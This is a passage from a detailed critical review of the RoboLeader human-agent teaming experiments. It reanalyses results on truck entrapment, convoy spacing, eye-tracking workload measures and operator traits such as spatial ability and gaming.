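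| SA questions answered correctly | 76.2% | 68.7% | 69.8% | 71.8% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 63.9 | 55.5 | 59.6 | 60.2 |

The level of assistance significantly affected how long people took to trap the truck (F(3, 24) = 4.29, p < 0.05). They took longer by hand than with any of the three levels of help, and those three did not differ significantly from one another.

These averages count everyone who failed as having taken the full 20 minutes. When Chen and Barnes removed the failures, the differences in time were no longer significant. Among people who trapped the truck, the average works out to about 11 minutes under manual control and between 8 and 9.5 minutes with RoboLeader. Removing the failures makes manual control look better than it was, because it drops the people who had the most trouble with it. RoboLeader's clearest benefit was that fewer people failed to trap the truck.

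The percentages imply that 17 of 27 people succeeded under manual control (one person's result seems to be missing), 27 of 28 with waypoint completion alone, and 24 of 28 at each of the other two levels. Chen and Barnes report a highly significant difference between manual control and the average of the three assisted levels (χ²(1, N = 27) = 11.9, p < 0.001). But one gets this value by comparing 17 successes out of 27 with a fixed rate of 86%, as if that rate were known exactly. This comparison also ignores that the same people did all four missions.

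The result for waypoint completion alone still holds. Ten people failed under manual control and only one failed with waypoint completion, so at least nine went from failure to success with this help, and at most one did the opposite. Chance would produce such a lopsided result only about 1% of the time. Four people failed at each of the other two levels, and without knowing who they were, one can't tell whether the improvement over manual control was more than chance.

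Workload was lower at all three assisted levels than under manual control, but the overall effect was not significant. The difference was significant only when Chen and Barnes pooled the assisted levels, which averaged 58.4, and compared them with manual control (t(26) = 2.93, p < 0.01). RoboLeader therefore probably made the work feel easier, but the experiment doesn't establish this for each level separately.

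Situation awareness did not differ significantly between the levels, although scores were highest under manual control. Participants had learned the questions and practised answering them during training, so the scores may partly reflect what they had chosen to track.

### The search for insurgents did not improve

RoboLeader again made no significant difference to how many insurgents people found. Chen and Barnes think people kept watching the truck and judging the plans even when they no longer had to draw the routes. People must look at the map repeatedly to check whether the robots have a moving truck surrounded, so no longer drawing routes may leave them little extra time to watch the videos. Spatial ability affected the search, while gaming experience mattered more for situation awareness.

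According to the article, people found 44–48% of the insurgents, compared with about three quarters of the targets in the four-robot missions of the first experiment. Chen and Barnes infer that the chase drew attention away from the videos. This is plausible, but the 2011 report had earlier put the detection rate in the same experiment at 61–64%, which would make the drop from the first experiment much smaller. The article doesn't explain the change. Both ends of the range fell by about a quarter, possibly because the researchers later counted more insurgents as possible to find.

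The result for full automation also changed. In the 2011 report, Chen and colleagues measured performance by the entrapment score, and full automation did significantly better than all the other levels (F(3, 24) = 10.61, p < 0.0001). The abstract of the conference paper, *Effectiveness Of Roboleader For Dynamic Re-Tasking In An Urban Environment*, also reports that full automation was best. The 2012 article states that the final analysis did not use the entrapment scores, and that analysis shows no advantage for full automation.

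The article's measures, whether people trapped the truck and how soon, are a better test than the entrapment score because they are more independent of RoboLeader's method. RoboLeader chose end points by assigning robots to escape routes, and the entrapment score counted how many escape routes had a robot assigned. A high score for full automation therefore mostly shows that the software followed its own rule.

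### People changed nearly half of the automatic plans

Under full automation, people rejected or modified 47% of RoboLeader's plans. Those who did so more often did not perform significantly better or worse, nor did they report a different workload.

Chen and Barnes suspect flaws in the algorithm but do not identify any. The closest-robot-first rule could be one, because it sometimes leaves an escape route open longer than necessary. The need for approval could be another cause. The truck kept moving while the supervisor studied a plan, so a plan that was good when it appeared may have needed changing a few seconds later.

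This helps explain why choosing the end points automatically brought no visible gain. If people had to check every plan and change almost half of them, full automation saved them little work compared with choosing the end points themselves. Chen and Barnes conclude that it may be better to give the person an active part and let the agent do the laborious work than to have the person only approve or reject plans. The averages are consistent with this, but the experiment was too small to show that waypoint completion was better than full automation.

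### Why the feedback display did not help

The fairest test of the display compares waypoint completion with and without it. People with the display took 1.8 minutes longer on average to trap the truck, three more of them failed, and they rated their workload four points higher. The article reports no significant difference in time, and the questionnaires showed no sign that people found RoboLeader more useful or trusted it more when they had the display. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in time, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from half a minute faster with the display to four minutes slower, so a large benefit is unlikely.

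To explain this, Chen and colleagues suggested in 2011 that the map already showed people enough to trap the truck. The truck moved at walking pace, so people had plenty of time to see which streets around it were open. In the 2012 article, Chen and Barnes added that the separate display may have made the task slightly harder, because people had to look back and forth between it and the map. They recommended putting the display's information on the map.

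Moving the bars might not be enough, because the score left out information needed to improve the plan. A score of 50 could mean that two of four streets were open, but the bar did not show which two. A person had to check the map to find out, and the score then added little. Drone operators in a study by Cummings and colleagues had also gained nothing from a warning without a solution.

The score may also have been hard to use because it moved in jumps. With two escape routes, changing one end point could raise it from 50 to 100, while getting a robot to the right place a minute earlier might not change it at all. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) repeat a related warning from Cummings and Bruni that people can misjudge the true costs of different plans when the cost is very sensitive to changes in the plan.

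A faster truck would help test these explanations. If the map was enough only because people had time to study it, the display should become more useful as the truck speeds up. If the problem was that the score did not show where the gap was, people would still do no better with the display, but marking the open streets on the map should help.

### Whether a score is an explanation

This result is weak evidence about whether operators benefit from seeing an agent's reasoning, because the display showed very little of it. With waypoint completion, the operator chose where each robot should end up, so the entrapment score rated the operator's own decision. It did not explain why RoboLeader had picked one route over another.

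Under full automation, RoboLeader chose the end points, so people had a reason to ask why it chose them. A score of 100 did not explain the choice or give people a claim they could check. An explanation might have been that robot 2 was going to the northern intersection because it was the closest robot to an open escape route. A person could have checked that claim against the map and objected that robot 3 was better placed.

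The score also did little to help people spot bad automatic plans. Under the published rule, RoboLeader assigned robots to the escape routes first, so with four robots its plan would score 100 whenever the truck had four or fewer escape routes, whether the plan was fast or slow. People still changed nearly half of the plans, so they must often have judged them by something else, most likely the map.

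In their 2014 report, Chen and colleagues separate what an agent intends to do from its reasons and the results it expects. The entrapment score comes closest to an expected result, but it is incomplete because it leaves out whether the robots will arrive in time. A real prediction would have included the estimated time until the trap closed, or the chance that the truck would get out first. To explain the plan, RoboLeader would have had to show which streets it was trying to block and the reason for each robot's assignment.

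The experiment can't show whether even this simple score helped people judge RoboLeader's choices, because every mission with full automation included the display. A fifth level, with automatic end points and no display, would have tested that. Later RoboLeader experiments tested actual explanations. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) report in *Humans and Autonomy* that short written reasons helped operators avoid misusing the agent, but unnecessary information made their performance worse.

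## The fourth experiment: leading a convoy while watching for threats

In the first and third experiments, people found about as many targets without RoboLeader as with it. In the fourth, they clearly found more with help, but the help that mattered was simpler software that kept three vehicles the right distance apart, not route planning.

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control*, had 30 people from the Orlando area (21 men and 9 women, mean age 24.7) act as vehicle commanders. Each commander took a convoy of a drone, a ground robot and their own manned vehicle through a simulated city. The manned vehicle followed the robot. The drone had to stay within 200 metres of the robot, and the robot within 50 metres of the manned vehicle.

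The commander also had to protect the convoy. Cameras on the manned vehicle showed its surroundings in two wide pictures, one facing forward and one facing back, and the robot's camera showed the road ahead. The commander had to click on any armed civilian or armed vehicle and ignore unarmed civilians and friendly soldiers. Some threats were visible only as the convoy approached, and others only in the rear picture after it had passed.

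Each mission contained 30 threats, but the researchers scored people only on the threats near the route they took. A fire, a blocked road or an intelligence report called for a new route six times per mission. Each mission also included five questions about situation awareness.

Everyone did three missions, one at each level of assistance, in varied order:

| Level of assistance | Spacing | Routes |
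|---|---|---|
| Manual | The commander paused and restarted vehicles | The commander moved the waypoints |
| Semi-autonomous | Automatic | The commander moved the waypoints |
| Fully autonomous | Automatic | RoboLeader proposed a route, and the commander accepted, rejected or changed it |

Two conference papers from 2013 almost certainly describe the same 30 people as the Army report: *Effects Of Individual Differences On Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Robot Control* (Chen, Quinn and colleagues) and a two-page summary, *Human-Agent Teaming For Robot Management In Multitasking Environments* (Chen and colleagues). Neither abstract gives the number of participants, but the vehicles, levels of assistance and pattern of results match the Army report. The summary's co-authors also include Daniel Barber and David Adams, whose help with the simulation the Army report acknowledges. The three publications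 should therefore count as one experiment.

### Most of the benefit came from automatic spacing

| | Manual | Automatic spacing | Spacing and route proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats found | 54.6% | 65.3% | 63.5% |
| False reports per mission | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| SA questions answered correctly | 70.7% | 76.0% | 76.7% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 69.1 | 55.2 | 47.5 |

With automatic spacing, people found 10.7 percentage points more of the threats than under manual control (p < 0.001), or about three more threats if all 30 were near their route. When RoboLeader also proposed routes, they found 1.8 points fewer than with spacing alone, a drop small enough to be chance. The published averages and significance levels suggest a margin of error of about five points either way, so the true effect of route proposals might be anywhere from two fewer threats found to one more.

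It is debatable how much of the improvement was due to RoboLeader. Wright and colleagues describe spacing as part of its assistance, but they also write that the spacing relied on the vehicles' own leader–follower algorithms. Such software does not need an agent that understands the mission. The U.S. Army's *Leader–Follower vehicles to offer Army increased operational capability* describes 60 systems, issued to one transport company, that let unmanned trucks follow a manned one. RoboLeader's route planning, which the earlier experiments had tested, again brought no visible gain in the search.

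A commander who kept the convoy's spacing by hand had to check it throughout the mission, because any vehicle could fall behind or get too far ahead. Route planning in the first experiment was only an occasional task, with six new routes in a mission designed to last 25 to 40 minutes. An assistant can free far more attention by taking over a continuous task than an occasional one, even if the occasional task is harder.

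The experiment tested route proposals only in combination with automatic spacing, so it can't show how much they would have helped commanders who managed the spacing by hand. Those commanders were the busiest, and might have gained more from help with routes than those who already had time to spare. Testing this would have required a fourth level, with route proposals and manual spacing.

Workload, by contrast, fell by 13.9 points with automatic spacing and by another 7.8 with route proposals (p = 0.004), so about a third of the total reduction came from the route proposals. Each participant rated their workload at all three levels of automation, which makes such differences easier to detect than in the first experiment.

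People knew which level of automation they were using, and might have expected more automation to make the mission easier. But someone who no longer has to think about detours may also find the work less tiring without gaining much time to search the camera feeds.

Wright and colleagues don't report how often commanders changed RoboLeader's proposals, and they don't describe programming it to make errors. One participant commented on never having had to re-route it. In the third experiment, by contrast, people changed or rejected almost half of the automatic plans. Planning for the convoy may have been easier, since RoboLeader had to get around a fixed obstacle rather than surround a truck that kept turning.

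### Did people know more about the situation?

Wright and colleagues write in their discussion that RoboLeader improved situation awareness. Their own analysis found no significant difference between the levels (p = 0.427). The percentages correspond to 106, 114 and 115 correct answers out of 150, so the whole improvement from manual control to full assistance was nine answers among 30 people. It may be real, but the experiment doesn't establish it. (People with lower spatial ability did seem to gain more than the others.)

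The result is still fairly encouraging for automatic spacing. Many of the questions were about the map, such as where the robot was, which area was on fire, or which part of the route had changed last. With automatic spacing, commanders spent about half as much of their looking time on the map but answered at least as many questions correctly. One participant complained that automating both routing and spacing "leaves the user less spatially aware". The average scores do not show such a loss, although five questions per mission may be too few to detect a modest one.

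The false reports are harder to interpret. Wright and colleagues report significantly more of them with automatic spacing alone than at either of the other levels, and suggest that people had become complacent or trusted the automation too much. But the overall difference was not significant (p = 0.079), and neither was the comparison with manual control (p = 0.058). RoboLeader also didn't point out threats, so the false reports can't have come from trusting false cues.

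A simpler explanation is that people with more time for the cameras also reported more figures they were unsure about. Someone who clicks more readily will catch more real threats but also make more false reports. The small drop in both at the highest level could then mean that people became slightly more cautious rather than worse at searching. The differences in false reports are all less than one per mission, out of several hundred people and objects that someone could have clicked on by mistake.

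### Where the commanders looked

An infrared camera recorded people's eye movements 60 times a second. The first two experiments did not record eye movements. The next table combines the three panels of each wide picture.

| Share of looking time | Manual | Automatic spacing | Spacing and route proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map | 37.4% | 19.0% | 18.3% |
| Forward cameras | 34.0% | 47.9% | 47.5% |
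| Rear cameras | 19.6% | 20.4% | 21.3% |
| Ground robot's camera | 5.4% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| Drone's camera | 1.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

These figures are the experiment's best explanation for the search results. With automatic spacing, people looked at the map less and spent most of the time they saved on the forward cameras. Route proposals barely changed where they looked. A commander still has to find each proposed route on the map and judge it, so the agent may save the work of drawing a route without much reducing the time spent looking at the map.

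The extra attention hardly raised the share of looking time spent on the rear cameras, although some threats were visible only there. The centre of the screen naturally attracts the eye, and most people would also expect danger to appear in the forward view. So a commander who needs to watch in all directions may need help dividing attention, as well as more time.

Participants also made little use of the drone's camera. The researchers had expected those with good situation awareness to watch it, but how people looked at it did not predict their scores. Several participants said it was useless or that they hardly used it. They had good reason to look elsewhere, since they couldn't mark threats in its picture. Earlier, people with three robots had also made little use of the extra viewpoints, so adding a camera does not guarantee that people will use it.

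Commanders looked at the message area about four times per mission at the first two levels, although there were six route changes. Wright and colleagues infer that busy commanders relied on the sound and the coloured areas on the map instead of reading the text. With route proposals, commanders looked nine times on average, which the researchers attribute to having more time. But RoboLeader also sent messages there, so commanders may have had more to read.

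How long people looked at a camera did not predict how many threats they found. Wright and colleagues tested four measures of looking behaviour for each of the seven camera panels in which people could mark threats, at all three levels of assistance. Only one of these 84 tests was significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about four. That test was for the average length of fixations on the ground robot's camera with full assistance. In their discussion, Wright and colleagues attribute better detection to longer fixations, but the coefficient in their appendix is negative, which would mean that people with longer fixations found fewer threats.

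This is compatible with the explanation for the average improvement. Automatic spacing can help a person by leaving more time to watch the cameras, even if a skilled observer with little time finds as many threats as a less skilled one with plenty. The four measures also overlap heavily, since more glances usually mean more fixations, and their effects are hard to separate with 30 people.

### Fixations, pupils and blinks as signs of workload

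The researchers also wanted to know whether eye movements could show how hard people were working. An eye tracker could, in principle, measure this continuously without interrupting anybody, whereas a questionnaire after the mission can't show when the work became too much.

They used earlier research to interpret five measures:

- A fixation is a period in which the eyes stay on one point. Higher workload had gone with fewer fixations, while experienced people tended to make more and shorter ones.
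- The average length of a fixation was a second measure of how efficiently people searched.
- Pupils get larger with mental effort, but also with interest, and they respond to light and to the direction in which a person is looking.
- Blinks become more frequent with fatigue and workload.
- A saccade is the jump from one fixation to the next. Shorter saccades had gone with difficult searches and higher workload.

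The table gives the averages for four of the measures. The *p*-values are for the overall difference between the levels.

| | Manual | Automatic spacing | Spacing and route proposals | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixations per mission | 4,384 | 5,067 | 5,007 | 0.001 |
| Pupil diameter (tracker's units) | 14.7 | 14.1 | 13.8 | 0.005 |
| Blinks (apparently per minute) | 14.2 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 0.106 |
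| Length of saccades (tracker's units) | 10.6 | 7.8 | 11.5 | 0.052 |

Fixations and pupil size both suggest that manual control was the hardest. Pupils were smallest with route proposals, as the workload ratings would predict, but the number of fixations hardly differed between the two assisted levels. Blinks followed the same pattern as fixations, but the overall difference in blinks was not significant. Wright and colleagues raise the possibility that the two assisted levels were equally demanding, and that people reported less workload with route proposals because they were bored or less engaged.

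The saccade results do not fit either reading well. Saccades were shortest with automatic spacing alone and longest with route proposals. Wright and colleagues take the shorter saccades as evidence of more efficient scanning, although they had introduced shorter saccades as a sign of difficulty. If shorter saccades can indicate either, they are weak evidence of how hard people were working.

The fixation counts also have a problem that has nothing to do with workload. Multiplying the number of fixations by their average length gives the total time for which the tracker recorded the eyes at rest:

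Manual: 4,384 × 0.247 s ≈ 18.0 minutes

Full assistance: 5,007 × 0.235 s ≈ 19.6 minutes

So longer recordings could account for more than half of the increase in fixations. Participants worked through the missions at their own pace, and Wright and colleagues do not report how long missions lasted at each level. The tracker may also have failed to detect people's eyes more often under manual control. Fixations per minute would have been a better measure. Longer missions could also have helped people's search a little, but they can't explain why people looked at the map so much less.

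The change in pupil size was only about 6%, and it also has an alternative explanation. Under manual control, people spent twice as much of their time looking at the map as they did with help. If the map was darker than the camera pictures, or at a different angle to the tracker, their pupils could have measured larger even with the same mental effort. The researchers could have separated mental effort from these effects by comparing pupil size while people looked at the same part of the screen.

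### The eye measures rarely matched people's ratings

Wright and colleagues then tested whether participants' eye movements correlated with their workload ratings or situation awareness. Five eye measures, three levels and two outcomes gave 30 correlations. Three were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce one or two.

The clearest correlation was under manual control, where people who made more fixations rated their workload as higher (r = 0.47, p = 0.009). The researchers had made the opposite interpretation when comparing the levels, taking fewer fixations to mean more work. At the two assisted levels, the correlation was weak and not significant.

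Another significant correlation linked more fixations to worse situation awareness, but only with automatic spacing (r = −0.435). At the other two levels, people with more fixations tended to have better awareness, though not significantly. The third significant correlation linked shorter saccades to higher workload under manual control (r = −0.425), which does agree with earlier research. Pupil size and blinks were not significantly related to workload or awareness at any level.

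Eye movements may still be useful for measuring workload despite these weak correlations. Some people may always have larger pupils or blink more than others, regardless of the task. These differences can hide a correlation across people even if each person's pupils respond to the work. A fairer test would be to check whether the people whose pupils shrank most between two levels also reported the largest drop in workload. Wright and colleagues do not report this comparison.

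The mismatch is also fairly common with physiological measures. *Enhancing the effectiveness of human robot teaming with a closed loop system* (2019) notes that they can be less sensitive than rating scales, respond to only some kinds of demand, or pick up general stress. In the convoy experiment, the record of where people looked was much more useful than the attempts to infer effort from their eyes, because it required fewer assumptions and showed what people stopped doing when the software took over.

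### Is there a best level of assistance?

Designers often recommend a medium level of automation. With too little help, people are overloaded, and with too much, they may stop paying attention and miss the machine's mistakes. On average, people found slightly more threats when only spacing was automated than when the system also proposed routes. Wright and colleagues conclude that their results suggest a medium level is best, but the difference is too small to support that claim.

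Wright and colleagues' main evidence that there can be too much automation is a difference between two groups of 15 people. Those who scored above the median on a test of spatial orientation did best with automatic spacing and worse when RoboLeader also proposed routes, while those below the median kept improving slightly. The interaction between spatial orientation and level of automation was significant (p = 0.030), but it covers all three levels, including the large change from manual control. Wright and colleagues do not report a separate test of the high scorers' drop when route proposals were added.

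The drop is also small in practical terms. The two groups were the same size and the overall average fell by 1.8 points, so the better group's loss exceeded the other group's gain by only 3.6 points, or about one threat out of 30. The researchers found no sign of an interaction when they divided people by their other spatial test, which involved comparing rotated cubes (p = 0.881).

Wright and colleagues suggest that the skilled group became disengaged at the highest level of assistance. They point out that pupil size fell with each step of assistance among people with high attentional control. But those people did not necessarily have high spatial ability, since the two traits were independent in this sample. The difference in pupil response between people with high and low attentional control was also not significant (p = 0.106), and commanders in general did not look away from the cameras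 when they got route proposals.

The experiment was also poorly suited to detecting the harm that too much automation can do. As in the first experiment, the researchers describe no agent errors that an inattentive person could have missed, so full assistance might do worse in the field than it did here. A better test would have used an agent that sometimes failed and counted how many of its bad routes people caught.

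A more basic problem with the idea of a best level is that the experiment compared combinations of automated tasks, not increasing amounts of automation in one task. The semi-autonomous level fully automated spacing and left route planning to the commander. The next level added help with route planning, but the commander still had to approve the suggested routes. The results give a designer good reason to automate spacing first, but no reason to think that automating it only partly would work better.

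Other experiments in the same Army programme also suggest choosing between human and autonomous control task by task. Barnes and colleagues write that the programme was looking for "sweet spots" between the two. In one study they describe, which used robots in a scale model of an Iraqi city, software was much better than people at noticing a possible hazard and stopping the robot, with 67% accuracy compared with 37% under manual control. People were more useful for identifying what the robot had stopped for.

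In the programme's simulation with pedestrians, the best results came from letting the robot act unless the operator overrode it. Operators could correct many of an unreliable robot's bad decisions and lost little of a reliable robot's accuracy. Overriding only when necessary gives the operator less to do than approving every proposal. The third RoboLeader experiment hinted at the opposite, since people did at least as well choosing the end points themselves as only reviewing complete plans.

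Automatic spacing alone produced nearly all the improvement in finding threats that the experiment could detect. Adding route proposals reduced the convoy commander's workload further, which could justify them on long missions where fatigue matters, provided that the commander can still tell when a proposal is wrong.

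## Which operators did well: spatial ability, attentional control and gaming

Operators with the same amount of help often performed very differently. When operators led the convoy entirely by hand, those with a good sense of direction answered 84% of the questions about the situation correctly, and the others answered 57% correctly. Automatic spacing, the most useful form of help in that experiment, raised the average by only about five points. If such differences are real and lasting, the Army might gain as much from choosing its operators carefully as from improving the agent.

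### How the researchers measured people

Before each experiment, participants took two timed tests of *spatial ability*, which is skill at mentally rotating objects and keeping one's orientation. In the Cube Comparison Test, people have three minutes to decide whether each of 21 pairs shows the same cube in different positions. Their score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, so guessing doesn't raise it on average.

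The Spatial Orientation Test has 32 questions about compass directions that require people to imagine facing another way. A computer records speed and accuracy. In the convoy experiment, Wright and colleagues divided each person's average response time by the number of correct answers, so lower scores were better. Someone who took 8 seconds per question and got 28 right would score 0.29, and someone who took 12 seconds and got 20 right would score 0.60. The first three experiments combined the two tests into one score, while the convoy experiment scored them separately.

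The researchers measured attentional control with the same 21-item questionnaire as in the gunner experiment. Some items are about concentrating and others about switching between tasks. The answers agree well with one another (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency, is 0.88), but this does not show that people judge their own attention accurately.

Participants also reported how often they played video games. In the first three experiments, anyone who played daily or weekly counted as a frequent gamer. The gamer group in the convoy experiment was narrower, made up of the 13 of the 30 participants who played often and mostly played action games, which require quick reactions and good hand–eye coordination.

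The table compares people who scored high on each measure with people who scored low. A dash means the publications report no result.

| | First (30 people) | Second (40) | Third (28) | Fourth (30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial ability: search | Better | Better, but borderline | Better | Depended on level of assistance (orientation test only) |
| Spatial ability: routes or trapping the truck | – | Better | No effect | – |
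| Spatial ability: SA | No effect | – | – | Better, mainly without help (orientation test only) |
| Attentional control: search | No effect | – | – | – |
| Attentional control: other tasks | – | Better, mainly with miss-prone agents | No effect on trapping | – |
| Attentional control: workload | Lower | – | – | No effect |
| Frequent gaming: SA | Better with RoboLeader, not without it | No significant effect | Better | Better |
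| Frequent gaming: other results | Lower workload | Faster at resetting gauges | Trapped the truck more often by hand | – |

### Spatial ability helped people search

People with higher spatial ability found more targets in each of the first three experiments. In the first, spatial ability explained about a quarter of the variation in target counts that the other factors did not (partial eta squared 0.25). The figure was 0.10 in the second and, calculated from the published test result, 0.22 in the third.

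The result in the second experiment is borderline. In one of their two 2012 articles in the Army Research Laboratory volume, Chen and Barnes report a p-value of 0.045, but their test statistic, F(1, 35) = 4.1, corresponds to just over 0.05. Spatial ability also had no overall effect when they analysed all the tasks in that experiment together. Still, the effect was in the same direction in three experiments with different participants, which is true of no other trait in the table.

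Chen and Barnes think that people with high spatial ability scan a scene more effectively. In the first two experiments, these people enlarged the robots' videos more often, and in the second, their advantage was greater in the crowded city, where there was more to look through. In the first experiment's technical report, however, Chen and colleagues found that they clicked on more videos only when working without RoboLeader, but found more targets with or without it, so they must also have noticed more each time they looked.

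Spatial ability also mattered for routes, especially for people with MP60, the miss-prone agent that proposed a route for only two of the ten events. Among them, people with high spatial ability handled 74% of the events, and those with low spatial ability handled 56%. If everyone used both of RoboLeader's proposals, people with high spatial ability noticed and dealt with an average of 5.4 of the eight missed events, and those with low spatial ability 3.6. Only ten people had this agent, so each average comes from about five people.

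Spatial ability made no difference to whether people trapped the truck in the chase. People with high spatial ability changed or rejected 54% of RoboLeader's automatic plans, compared with 41% for others. They may have found it easier to picture what a plan would lead to and notice its faults, but changing more plans was not associated with better results.

### Did assistance close the gap?

The convoy experiment is the best evidence that assistance can make up for low spatial ability. Under manual control, the 15 people with better orientation scores scored 26.6 points higher in situation awareness than the other 15, a difference of more than one question in five. The gap narrowed with automatic spacing, and Wright and colleagues conclude that RoboLeader brought the weaker group nearly level with the better one.

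The averages suggest that the two groups ended up nearly level because the better group's awareness fell while the weaker group's rose. The groups were the same size, so the overall average, which was 76–77% at both assisted levels, lies halfway between theirs. If the better group had stayed at 84%, the weaker group would have reached only 68% or 69%, leaving a gap of about 15 points.

Scores on the cube test had no detectable relationship with awareness or with the number of threats people found. This makes some sense, since a commander has to match pictures from cameras facing different directions to a map, which is more like working out compass directions than comparing cubes. Data from the first three experiments could have been used to check this, but Chen and Barnes report only the combined score.

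Those experiments also give no sign that an agent helps people with low spatial ability more than others. In the first, people with high spatial ability found slightly more bombs with RoboLeader than without it, while people with low spatial ability didn't benefit, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). In the third, as RoboLeader did more, people with high spatial ability found more insurgents and the others found fewer. Chen and Barnes describe this as a trend and report no test of it.

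They suggest that an agent may be less useful to people with low spatial ability if working with it takes a lot of visual attention. This could reconcile the experiments' results, because automatic spacing in the convoy experiment halved the time people spent looking at the map, whereas RoboLeader's plans in the earlier experiments gave them more to check there. The weaker group's slight gain from route proposals in the convoy experiment fits this explanation less well.

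### Attentional control mattered when the agent missed events

Attentional control made the most difference in the second experiment. Across all five tasks combined, people with high scores did better than people with low scores when their agent missed events (p = 0.012), but not significantly better when it raised false alarms. Missed cues had also been a particular problem for people with low attentional control in the gunner experiment.

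With MP60, people with high attentional control handled 73% of the route events and people with low attentional control handled 60%. With MP90, which missed only two events out of ten, both groups handled 76%. Chen and Barnes think people with low attentional control are worse at noticing new icons on the map while doing several other things.

They also reset the gauges more slowly, especially when their agent had low reliability. For this result, Chen and Barnes report F(1, 35) = 84.7 and a partial eta squared of 0.31. These two numbers can't both be right, because each determines the other:

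partial eta squared = F ÷ (F + 35)

An F of 84.7 would give 0.71, while 0.31 would correspond to an F of about 15.7, which is still highly significant. Whichever number is the misprint, people with high attentional control were clearly faster, but the difference between explaining 31% and 71% of the remaining variation is considerable.

It is less certain that attentional control matters more with a miss-prone agent than with a false-alarm-prone one. Chen and Barnes do not report a direct test of the difference, and an effect can be significant in one group but not in another even if its true size is the same in both. People with false-alarm-prone agents also handled about 97% of the routes, which left almost no room for individual differences on that task. Scores on the other tasks had more room to vary, so a direct test would have been informative there.

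### Were they saving effort?

Before the experiment, Chen and Barnes expected people with low attentional control to act as "cognitive misers". The idea, from Feldman Barrett and colleagues, is that people with limited attention simplify a complicated job to make it manageable, for instance by letting the automation do the checking.

Their results fit this idea only partly. With a miss-prone agent, people with low attentional control did worse across the different tasks. If they had deliberately neglected the map to save attention for other tasks, they should have done better at those tasks. Chen and Barnes conclude that the poor scores reflect a lack of ability more than a strategy.

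This argument rules out a trade between tasks but not a general lack of effort, since someone who makes little effort throughout the mission will also do worse at everything. The third experiment is more helpful, because participants could save effort by accepting RoboLeader's plans. Those with low attentional control did not accept more of them than the others did. In the second experiment, participants with low attentional control didn't report more trust in the agent either.

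The eye-tracking results from the convoy experiment are ambiguous on this point. People with low attentional control made more fixations than the others at every level of assistance, but their pupils were smaller, which would normally suggest less mental effort. Wright and colleagues think that these people were already working at full capacity, so their pupils could not respond to changes in workload. Both differences narrowly missed significance (p = 0.065 and p = 0.058).

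The abstract of the same report makes a stronger claim, that people with high attentional control benefited from increasing assistance and people with low attentional control did not, but the results don't support it. The benefit for workload was about the same in both groups (p = 0.860), and the difference in benefit was not significant for the number of fixations (p = 0.614) or pupil size. The report gives no corresponding test for threats found or situation awareness, where a benefit would have mattered most. The main exception was that, under manual control, people with high attentional control looked at the left rear camera less often and more briefly than the others, and this difference disappeared with assistance. That is a very narrow basis for a general claim about who benefits from automation. The abstract of the conference paper by Chen and colleagues on the same experiment reports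 effects of gaming and spatial ability but none of attentional control.

### Gaming and gender

Frequent gamers had better situation awareness in the third and fourth experiments. In the first, they had better awareness only when working with RoboLeader, and in the second, their advantage was not significant (p = 0.076). Chen and Barnes point to earlier research in which players of action games had better visual short-term memory, which would help people remember where the robots had been.

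The evidence that gamers are better at the job as a whole is weaker. In the second experiment, Chen and Barnes report that gaming significantly affected performance across all the tasks, with p = 0.04, but their test statistic, F(5, 34) = 2.42, gives a p-value of about 0.056. Gamers did reset the gauges faster. In the third experiment, 14 of the 20 frequent gamers (70%) trapped the truck by hand, compared with 3 of the 7 others (43%). With groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, more than a third of the time.

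Even a reliable difference would not show that playing games makes people better operators, because people who are good at tracking moving things may enjoy games more.

In the first experiment, women rated the workload much higher than men did (75 vs. 56 with four robots, 77 vs. 63 with eight). They also reported more frustration, and with four robots they thought they had performed worse. Chen and colleagues don't report that the women found fewer targets, and they don't say how many of the women were frequent gamers. The journal article omits the gender difference and reports instead that frequent gamers rated the workload lower, so the two results may partly come from the same people. The third experiment had three women among its 28 participants, too few to settle the question.

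### Does the questionnaire measure attention?

In *Comparing Self-Report vs. Performance Measures of Attentional Control and Efficiency* (2024), Khodami, Battaglini and colleagues gave 143 people a self-report questionnaire on attentional control and the Attention Network Test. The test measures how well people stay alert, direct attention to a place, and resolve conflicts between competing signals. The questionnaire scores did not correlate significantly with any of these three measures.

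With 143 people, a correlation of about 0.17 would have been significant, so any real link is probably weak. The attention test is also imperfect, because it scores people by small, noisy differences between their reaction times. However, Judah and colleagues found that questionnaire scores correlated positively with objective measures of control, according to *Automaticity of Attentional Bias to Threat in High and Low Worriers*, a study that used a 20-item version of the questionnaire.

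This uncertainty affects some RoboLeader results more than others. The lower workload among people with high attentional control in the first experiment is the most doubtful result, since both measures are self-ratings. A generally confident person may report both good concentration and an easy mission. The convoy experiment did not reproduce the result (p = 0.777). The gauge times and route scores in the second experiment are more convincing, because the questionnaire predicted how people performed. It may have done so by measuring confidence or motivation as well as attention. An army would also have trouble using it for selection, because applicants can easily work out which answers to give.

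### What 30 people can show

The questions about situation awareness in the convoy experiment are a good example of the limits of these small groups. With five questions per mission, an individual's score moves in steps of 20 points. The standard deviations in the report, between 3.4 and 3.9 points, are impossibly small for such scores and are almost certainly standard errors. If so, multiplying them by the square root of 30 gives the real standard deviations, which are about 20 points. A comparison between two groups of 15 then has a standard error of

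20 × √(1/15 + 1/15) ≈ 7.3 points

An observed difference has to be about 15 points to be significant at the 5% level. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true difference has to be about 21 points, or slightly more than one question out of five. A true difference of 10 points would still matter in practice, but the experiment would detect it only about a quarter of the time, and would then overestimate it as 15 points or more. So even if the 26.6-point gap between people with good and poor orientation scores is real, it may be an overestimate.

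Testing whether a trait matters more under one condition than another takes even more people. In the second experiment, this means estimating the effect of attentional control separately for the 20 people with miss-prone agents and the 20 with false-alarm-prone agents, then comparing the two estimates. The standard error of the difference is twice that of the overall effect of attentional control, so detecting a difference as large as the overall effect would take four times as many people.

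Wright and colleagues also lost information by splitting participants at the median, which treats someone just above the middle the same as the top scorer. For a normally distributed trait, this typically loses about as much precision as discarding a third of the participants. The first two experiments avoided this loss by using participants' actual test scores in their main analyses.

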